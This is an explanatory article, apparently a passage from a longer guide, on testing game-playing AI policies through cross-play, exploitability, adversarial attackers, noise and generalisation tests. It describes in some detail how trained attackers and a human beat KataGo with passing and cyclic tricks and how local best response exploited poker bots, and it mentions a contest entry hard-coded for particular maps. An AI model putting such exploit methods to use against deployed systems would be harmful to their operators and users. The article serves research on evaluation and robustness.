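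Cross-play can still be too easy a test. If all three runs had chosen the first convention, the policies would have worked well together but failed with a person used to the other one. Independent runs of one algorithm can converge on similar behaviour, as the Core War champions did, so the test needs partners from other algorithms and, where possible, people.

Ataraxos also has a version for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. In the two-player game, it averaged 24.65 points out of 25 over 10,000 games, with a standard error of 0.007. Copies of the same system played both seats, so the score measures how well the system cooperates with itself. It might score much lower with a partner who interpreted its hints differently.

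### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, tests how well policies perform with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) combines a *substrate*, which is the map and its physical rules, with a *background population* of other players in each test. Researchers may train their policies on the substrate but not with the background population, and the policies can't continue learning during the test. The original games have two to sixteen players.

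*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of test. In resident mode, the policies under test outnumber the strangers, which shows whether their way of cooperating survives a few unfamiliar players. In visitor mode the strangers are in the majority, so a policy may have to recognise and follow their conventions. If the policies under test occupy $N$ places and earn returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$, their score is

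$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

This formula leaves out what the background players earn, so a visitor could score well without cooperating, by taking from a shared resource that everyone else maintains.

In one public contest, high scores did not always seem to require cooperation. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries on 51 held-out scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results with a statistical model that estimates several cooperative abilities from an agent's scores and each scenario's demands. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not call for these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better cooperators. The organisers also reported that the winner used a policy hard-coded for particular substrates.

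Hard-coding could succeed because the contest tested policies with unfamiliar players but on familiar maps. Tešić and colleagues recommend describing more precisely which kinds of cooperation each scenario demands. Their estimates depend on those descriptions, so a mislabelled scenario could make a good cooperator look like a poor one. Two simpler changes would also help. Testing on unfamiliar maps would expose policies written for particular ones, and reporting the background players' returns would reveal policies that succeed by making those players worse off.

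## How badly does it do against an opponent trained to beat it?

A pursuer that doubles back round the pillar catches the circling evader within seconds, but tests against held-out pursuers will reveal this only if one of them doubles back. A harsher test is to freeze the evader's policy and train a new pursuer solely to catch it. The *best response* to a policy is the opponent that does best against it. The policy's *exploitability* is how much that opponent's score exceeds the value of the game under perfect play.

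### A weakness that averages hide

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors gains a point and the loser loses one. The perfect policy plays each option a third of the time and breaks even on average, so the value of the game is 0. Another policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Opponent | The policy's average gain per game |
|---|---|
| Plays all three equally often | 0 |
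| Always rock | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |

Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1. An opponent that always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. No opponent can do better, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. But the policy breaks even on average against equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, and comes out ahead if scissors players outnumber paper players. A policy can therefore have a good average score and still have a weakness that a very simple opponent could exploit for as long as the policy stays the same.

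Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the definitions as

$$b(\pi_i) = \arg\min_{\pi_{-i}} v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}), \qquad \delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i\big(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)\big).$$

Here $v_i$ is the expected payoff of player $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ is the opponent's policy, $b(\pi_i)$ is the best response to $\pi_i$, $v_i^*$ is the value of the game for player $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the shortfall. If the two players have different roles, exploitability is the average of their shortfalls. The two values then cancel, because one is minus the other, so you can calculate exploitability without solving the game.

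A policy with low exploitability doesn't necessarily win much. Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every game. Timbers and colleagues saw the same thing in Leduc, a very small version of poker, where a nearly perfect policy won only 30% of what a best response could have won against a weak opponent.

### Why large games allow only a lower bound

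Computing an exact best response requires covering every situation the game can reach. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$, and for Go, which has even more.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the usual way around this problem, which is to fix the policy under test and treat it as part of the environment. Finding a best response is then an ordinary single-agent problem, and you can use any learning or search method to look for an approximate solution.

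An attacker trained this way can't win more than the best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker gains 0.1 a game from the rock-heavy policy, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.1. If the attacker loses, a different attacker might still beat the policy.

### Attacking poker programs

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, attacked some of the best poker programs of the time with a method called *local best response*. It plays ordinary hands against a program whose strategy it can query:

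1. It starts by giving equal probability to every pair of private cards that the opponent could hold.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the opponent would take that action with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
3. It calculates the expected winnings of each action it could take, assuming that after the opponent's reply both players only check or call until the end.
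4. It chooses the best action, or folds if none has positive expected winnings.

When there is no bet to match, the expected winnings from a bet of size $a$ are

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)a\big],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $f$ is the probability that the opponent folds and $w$ is the probability of beating the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, the opponent would fold to a 10-chip bet 40% of the time, and the attacker would beat the remaining hands 45% of the time. The bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × (9 − 5.5) = 6.1 chips. If checking would give the attacker a 50% chance of winning the pot, it is worth 5, so the attacker bets.

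The table gives the losses in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

| Program | Loss to local best response |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so against a well-chosen opponent these programs would lose at least four times as much as they would by always folding. Tournament results did not reveal this weakness. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

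Much of the weakness came from the programs simplifying the game by treating groups of similar hands as identical, while the attacker used its exact cards. Act1 lost the least to local best response, even though Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Both losses are lower bounds on how much each program could lose, so a better attacker might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

### When the attack fails

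Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could use only those sizes, but this did not show that the program was unexploitable. An exact best response limited to the same sizes would have won 90, and local best response won 2,403 when it could use other sizes in the last two rounds.

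Local best response can also do worse when it has more betting options. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 619 when it could bet from the first round, but 5,062 when it had to check or call for the first two rounds. Because it looks only one action ahead, it bets too early, before it has more information about the opponent's cards.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written poker rule with a deeper search and a neural network trained specifically against the policy under test. They compared the two attackers on simple poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate.

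| Policy under attack | Share found by local best response | Share found by the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 99% | 69% |
| Acts at random | 65% | 99% |

Neither attacker was better overall. Local best response did well against the policy that always calls because its calculation assumes that opponents call. Running several different attackers and reporting the strongest result is therefore safer than relying on one.

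The same learned method worked against a chess program trained for 50,000 steps but not against one trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, rather than because the program had become robust. That seems likely, because the chess program was still weak. Without search, its network couldn't beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. The attacker also drew about 10% of its chess games against an opponent that moved at random, so its failure to beat an opponent is only weak evidence that the opponent is robust.

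Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that worked best against one defended agent often failed against others. Experimenters who claim that nobody could exploit a policy should therefore state how many attackers they tried, how they tuned them and how much computing they used.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

The best-known experiments of this kind tested KataGo, a superhuman Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that could play only legal moves. During training, the attackers could query KataGo's network in any position but couldn't read its weights.

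In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's moves as if the opponent were a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues' attackers instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from their own moves. An untrained attacker would almost never beat the full KataGo, so the researchers trained the attackers against older, weaker versions first and moved to stronger ones as the attackers improved. This gave the attackers early wins to learn from, which the chess attack had probably lacked.

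The first successful attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally remove the scattered stones as dead, but under the computer rules they stayed on the board, so KataGo received no points for the area around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

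Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick in their Go experiment. Because the trick could look like a dispute about scoring, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first attacker then lost every game, and the team trained another.

The second attacker discovered the *cyclic attack*. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a large group that forms a loop. It then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A much weaker human player could save the group with a simple move.

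| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already superhuman at a tiny fraction of the largest setting, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The last win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even the lower figure is remarkable. Wang and colleagues also took five positions where KataGo had made a losing move and had it search a billion positions from each. It still chose a losing move every time.

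To check that the loop itself caused the mistake, the researchers changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game. This broke the loop but didn't change who was winning or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo still assessed the position very differently after the change.

### From a program's tactic to a human's

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the attacker's games and then used the cyclic attack without computer help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts Pelrine one level below the top amateur rank. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. *Human games*, the team's collection of game records, adds that the attack also captured the loop in the remaining game, but the bot was far enough ahead to win anyway. Pelrine also won after giving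 the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The bot's builders had no connection with the team, and Pelrine had no access to the bot's network. A secret policy can therefore still be vulnerable if an attacker can practise against a similar one.

Pelrine's wins also show that a tactic can transfer better than the policy that discovered it. Against two other Go programs, the trained attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine could adapt the tactic and won six of nine games against Leela Zero, though Leela Zero used much less search in those games than it had against the attacker.

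### Why the attackers were poor players

The attackers that beat KataGo were bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing attacker by more than 250 points in both games. The cyclic attacker played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

This follows from the training, which rewarded the attacker only for beating KataGo. Surrounding the loop takes many slow moves, during which KataGo gains a huge lead elsewhere on the board. The attack is worthwhile if KataGo fails to defend the loop, but an opponent who saves it keeps the lead.

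The attackers became very specialised. As one attacker improved against the newest KataGo, it began to lose more often to a much weaker early version. Wang and colleagues' Go expert suspected that the early version was no better at recognising the trap, but happened to make many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do.

The games against people weren't entirely fair to the attacker, because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the attack transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

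The attackers' weakness against other players is evidence that they exploit a flaw in KataGo. An attacker that beat everyone might simply have been a better Go player. Here a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the novice, a cycle that can make ratings misleading. Testing KataGo against a held-out set of strong opponents would probably have missed the flaw, because nobody would have included a 17 kyu player.

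### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the new version searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of this extra training. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by building up from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

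| Network under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | newly trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
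| Vision transformer | retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage looks high because it includes the original attacker's training, and the vision transformer was trained relatively little. The extra training to adapt the attacker took about 73% as much computing as training the vision transformer.

All three defences failed, but they gave some protection. After the nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every earlier attacker in the series, and the newly trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well, but a slightly different loop, which a human would handle in the same way, could defeat the network again. This is a good reason to retrain the attacker after every repair, because testing with the old one would have made each defence look successful.

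A comment in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that KataGo might have one or two faults that further training could fix, or that there might always be another exploit to find. Tseng and colleagues' results don't fit either explanation neatly. Nearly all their effective attacks were cyclic, and KataGo's developer makes the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. That suggests a single persistent fault. But the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering, is quite different.

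*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs in one network and tests it against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current networks. A similar pattern appears in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where a defence for agents in the video game StarCraft II collapsed when the attackers retrained and their density changed.

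### Measuring the cost of an attack

In games without chance or hidden information, such as chess and Go, exploitability is a very coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play with a program that always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

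Tseng and colleagues define a policy's *training-compute robustness* at level $p$ as the least compute needed to train an attacker that uses no more compute per move than the policy and beats it in at least a share $1-p$ of games. Experiments can give only an upper limit, since somebody may find an attack that takes less compute to train. At the 50% level, the limit is never higher than the compute needed to train the policy itself, because an equally good copy would win half the games.

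They add two other standards. *Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a policy's results against an attacker improve as the policy gets more computing for each move. *Human robustness* means that a competent human who took over at the critical moments could not reliably do substantially better. KataGo fails this second standard because an amateur could save the loop almost every time. Human robustness is useful for judging a discovered tactic because it distinguishes positions that would defeat anyone from mistakes that are easy to avoid.

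### Finding many failures instead of one

Training an attacker usually yields one weakness, because once a trick works, training does little to push the attacker towards another. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) therefore used quality-diversity search to collect a variety of failures. They tested their method, MADRID, on TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football.

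MADRID searches for starting positions, each of which places the ball and 20 players on the pitch. It then compares TiZero with a *reference policy*, another player that may be weaker overall. The estimated *regret* is

$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T),$$

where $\theta$ is the starting position, $\pi_R$ is the reference policy and $\pi_T$ is TiZero. $V^\theta$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. If the reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero can't score against itself, the regret is 1. If TiZero would also have conceded a goal from there, the regret is 2.

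Regret excludes hopeless positions, because if no policy could avoid conceding, the reference policy does no better than TiZero and the regret is 0. The estimate is again a lower bound, because a perfect player would do at least as well as the reference policy.

The search uses MAP-Elites, with a separate map for each of 51 reference policies (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots). Each map has 160 cells for the position of the ball. Each starting position's score is its average regret over four short episodes.

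On random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and the reference policies scored about 70% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and identified several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal without being under pressure.
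- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker could walk past three of them.
- It shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better position first.
- It kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance of scoring.

This list is more useful than a single win rate to somebody repairing TiZero. But the number of filled cells can be higher than the number of separate faults, because the same offside mistake can occur all over the pitch.

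Luck may also have raised the regret scores, because MADRID keeps the positions with the highest average regret, and each average covers only four episodes. Rerunning the stored positions would give a fairer estimate.

A more serious question is whether the positions would ever occur in a match. KataGo's attacker had to reach its trap from an empty board while KataGo chose half the moves, but MADRID can place the players anywhere. A mistake in a position that never arises may have no effect on TiZero's results. Comparing the positions with records of TiZero's matches would show which faults matter most, and training an opponent to reach those positions would show whether it could exploit the faults deliberately.

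### Is the worst case the right standard?

Worst-case tests are useful because they find serious faults that ordinary use misses. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* defends the claim in its title on the grounds that strong human players can beat the strongest programs. That conclusion is reasonable if "superhuman" means superhuman against every opponent, but KataGo still beats professionals who play normally. KataGo can accurately be called superhuman or not superhuman, as long as the speaker specifies the opponents.

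An objection to this test is that real opponents seldom get unlimited practice against a fixed policy. The poker programs that lost heavily to local best response had still beaten nearly everyone they met in competition, and none of those rivals could look up the programs' action probabilities for every possible hand.

In cooperative games, a policy's worst-case score can be meaningless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested policies in a game where players need each other to earn rewards. An unrestricted attacker refused to collect any coins, so every policy scored zero, good or bad. The paper instead requires attackers to be *rational*, meaning that their behaviour must be the best way to play with at least one possible partner. These attackers couldn't just sabotage the game, and they found real weaknesses.

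For competitive games, limiting the attacker's resources is a sensible compromise. A trained attacker is a realistic opponent if anyone can download the policy and play millions of games against it, but varied held-out opponents are more informative if real opponents will meet it only a few times and can't study it first. It also matters whether the policy can change. Pelrine could repeat the same trick because the bot didn't learn from its losses, and Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program during use as a possible defence.

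The yard example shows how the choice depends on the opponents. The circling evader lasts 57.5 seconds on average against the eight pursuers that follow it, but only 5 against the two that double back. The late dodger lasts 40.9 and 36.5 seconds against the same two groups. If a share $q$ of future pursuers double back, the evaders do equally well when

$$57.5(1-q) + 5q = 40.9(1-q) + 36.5q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.35$. Circling is better on average if fewer than about 35% of pursuers double back, and dodging is better if more do.

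That share can change quickly once people know about the weakness. After Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, other players used it to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. An estimate based on past opponents would have put the risk close to zero, and it became useless once the attack was public.

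## Does it survive noise and changed conditions?

An evader that beats every pursuer on dry ground may slip and lose on wet ground. To test for this, experimenters keep the policy fixed and change the conditions. The result depends on what they change and by how much. Some of the most serious failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

### What a test can change

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of more than 60 tasks, mostly with simulated robots, for testing how well agents cope with disturbances. It sorts disturbances by whether they affect what the agent observes, what the agent does or the environment itself. The table divides changes to the environment more finely and adds a change of task.

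| What changes | Example in the yard | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The pursuer appears half a metre from its true position | The tactic works without exact information |
| Actions | One step in ten goes in a random direction | The evader can recover from its own slips |
| Dynamics | Wet ground makes turning slower | The tactic doesn't depend on one exact level of grip |
| Starting state | The pursuer starts next to the pillar | The tactic doesn't need a favourable opening |
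| Rules | A round lasts 120 seconds instead of 60 | The tactic's advantage doesn't come from the old time limit |
| Whole task | The evader must also carry a ball | The policy has a skill that is useful outside the original game |

Passing the test in one row is only weak evidence of how the policy will do in the others. A policy may also pass because it never used whatever was changed. For example, an evader that ignores the pursuer will perform the same when its view of the pursuer is blurred.

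### Noise

Gu and colleagues distinguish noise that is present during both training and testing from noise that appears only during testing. In one experiment, they added random errors to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance fell quickly as the errors grew, especially when it had trained without them. Adding noise only during testing is the relevant check for a behaviour that has already been discovered, because retraining under noise might produce a different tactic.

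Passing a test with random noise is weaker evidence of robustness than passing one with noise chosen to hurt performance. A four-legged robot, for example, did worse when a language model picked the errors in its observations than it did with random errors from the same range.

Noise can also reverse a ranking. In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues compared six programs on four simple video games, running each program 500 times on each game. The programs choose their moves by simulating what might happen next. In the noisy versions, a random action replaced the intended one 25% of the time in the real game, in the program's simulations or in both. The table shows the average percentage of games won by OLETS, which had won the 2014 competition for such programs, and OLMCTS, a sample program that the organisers supplied.

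| Where the noise was | OLETS | OLMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Game and simulations | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Game only | 40.3 | 68.5 |
| Simulations only | 63.8 | 83.1 |

With noise in both the game and the programs' simulations, OLETS dropped from first to last under the competition's points system, and OLMCTS rose from joint fourth to first. By average win rate the changes were slightly smaller, with OLETS falling from second to fifth and OLMCTS rising from third to first. Both programs did worst when the noise was in the game but not in their simulations. A report should therefore state how much noise there was and whether the policy had any way to anticipate it.

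### Changing the rules

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested fixed strategies in games whose rules had changed. By "novelty" they mean a change in the environment, not a new behaviour. They ran 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 sets of payoffs, and ten simple poker strategies under five rule changes.

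In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original version, each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns 0.

Let $A_j(i,m)$ be the score of agent $i$ against agent $m$ under rule change $j$, scaled so that the two players' scores add up to 1, and let $A_0$ be the scores under the original rules. For $n$ agents, the two measures are

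$$r_i^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \ne i} A_j(i,m), \qquad \text{Impact}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne m}\big|A_j(i,m) - A_0(i,m)\big|.$$

*Per-agent robustness* is an agent's average score under the new rules. *Global impact* is the average amount by which a rule change moves the scores. If a change moves one pair's scores from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each, that pair contributes 0.1 to the average.

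In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the scores of 27 of the 30 agents changed significantly at the 99% level. Agents that always cooperated or always defected had robustness values from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs. The values for Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, stayed within a narrow range. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect, as it should. In poker, the most disruptive changes were making the players swap hands before the showdown (an impact of about 0.09) and allowing only all-in bets or folds after the first shared cards (about 0.07).

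A basic weakness of the robustness measure is that it records how well an agent does under the new rules rather than how much its performance changes. The poker player with the highest average robustness acted at random. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute its score to having no pattern that new rules could disrupt. But it was already doing well under the old rules, when one of the more elaborate strategies took only 24% of the money against it. Subtracting each agent's original average, $r_i^{(j)} - r_i^{(0)}$, would separate the change in its performance from how well it played originally.

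Even that wouldn't detect a change that hurts everyone. The scores in each pairing add up to 1, so the average robustness of all the agents is always 0.5. With one set of payoffs, both players earn 60 if they choose the same action and 20,000 if they choose differently. Two players who always chose differently would each earn more than 300 times as much as two who always matched. But every agent scored 0.5, because the two players in a pair always earn the same amount. Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy had become irrelevant, even though it affects how much both players earn.

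Tit-for-Tat's consistency is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes partly from rarely getting far ahead of any opponent. Tit-for-Tat copies the opponent's previous move, so the number of times each player exploits the other can differ by at most one, however long the game lasts. The two players therefore usually finish with similar totals under almost any payoffs.

### New levels and new tasks

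A policy can also succeed by memorising the places where it trained. Suppose an evader lasts 55 seconds on average in the 50 yards where it trained, each with differently placed pillars, but only 30 seconds in 50 new ones. The 25-second difference is its *generalisation gap*. Like any measure of stability, the gap means little without the scores behind it.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that researchers commonly trained and evaluated agents in the same fixed environment. CoinRun, a platform game OpenAI introduced that year, and its successor Procgen, a collection of 16 games, made it easier to measure how much worse agents perform on levels they weren't trained on. A program generates as many levels as experimenters want, so they can easily keep some for testing.

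New levels can still be very similar to old ones. *Assessing Generalization* distinguishes interpolation, where test conditions are similar to those in training, from extrapolation, where they fall outside the training range. If the training yards are 10 to 20 metres wide, a new 15-metre yard tests interpolation and a 40-metre yard tests extrapolation. A policy that succeeds in the 15-metre yard may have learned to handle only widths within the training range.

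Some searches discover a learning rule instead of a policy. A learning rule determines how an agent changes its policy in response to experience. In Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the rule is a neural network. Many agents use it to learn different games, and the search adjusts the rule so that they learn better. To test the finished rule, researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents in environments that the search did not use. The agents still practise in those environments.

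The search that produced Disco57 used 57 Atari games, and Disco57 was then tested on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. The search for the next version, Disco103, used all three collections, so Procgen and DMLab-30 were unseen environments only for Disco57. Both versions were also tested on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat leading algorithms on a number of benchmarks and performed well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions. It also improved when the search used more, and more varied, environments. An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), had carried over from toy problems to Atari but mostly performed worse than standard algorithms there.

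In an outside test, Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used Disco103 to train small networks for 4 million steps on six tasks. Four of the tasks were Atari games, in which the agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed algorithm, and with GREMLIN, a new rule discovered in 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives the average score over five agents, and higher scores are better.

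| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. The most surprising result is on Breakout, where the rule did barely better than an untrained one even though the game was among those used to discover it. Using a game in discovery evidently didn't guarantee success on it when the form of the observations, the network and the training time all changed. This doesn't refute DeepMind's results, which came from larger networks and, on Atari, up to 200 million steps. Gaspard also notes that an unsuitable learning rate or a network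 that is too small can make a useful rule perform poorly.

GREMLIN's results show how much easier interpolation can be. On four held-out games from the same random generator, its agents closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six tasks designed by people, they always scored below DQN. If Gaspard had tested only on new games from the generator, GREMLIN would have looked nearly as good as DQN.

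Adding another learner also changes the task. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents with Disco103 alongside partners that were also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066. But when the trained agent was paired with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.119 lower than when both were untrained. The partner's improvement and the fit between the two therefore accounted for more than the whole gain. The team's score alone would have been misleading, though this result doesn't prove that the agent had lost skill, since it may have learned to rely on a competent partner.

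The ranking also depended on the length of training. MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams of agents, was ahead in the shorter runs, but Disco103 overtook it in runs with eight times as many steps.

### When no failures appear

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

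$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A policy that fails once in 200 rounds could easily have passed.

The trials must be independent. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic and the 300 trials repeat ten starting positions 30 times each, they contain only ten different results, and the bound on the failure rate is 26%. Selecting policies by their trial results also makes those results misleading. If a search produces 100 policies that each fail 1% of the time, about five will get through 300 trials without a failure. If the experimenter reports only those, the trials are no longer evidence that they are safer than the rest.

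In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show how large $n$ may need to be. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand over about 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000. A test as long as the training run would have had a 6.5% chance of recording no falls. When they compared 50 versions, 36 never fell in ordinary testing, so the tests couldn't show which of those 36 was most reliable.

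### Searching for rare failures

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If condition $X_t$ has probability $p(X_t)$ in normal use and $q(X_t)$ in the test, and $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,c_t.$$

Suppose the pursuer starts within a metre of the evader in one round in 1,000 and catches it immediately in half of those rounds. If nothing else causes a failure, the failure probability is 0.05%, and 1,000 ordinary rounds have a 61% chance of containing no failures. If the experimenter instead uses a close start in half of the 1,000 test rounds, about 250 rounds will fail. Each failure is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra close starts, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 0.05%.

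It is hard to know which conditions are dangerous. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that the ideal test distribution can't be constructed in practice, because constructing it requires the failure probability that the experimenter wants to estimate.

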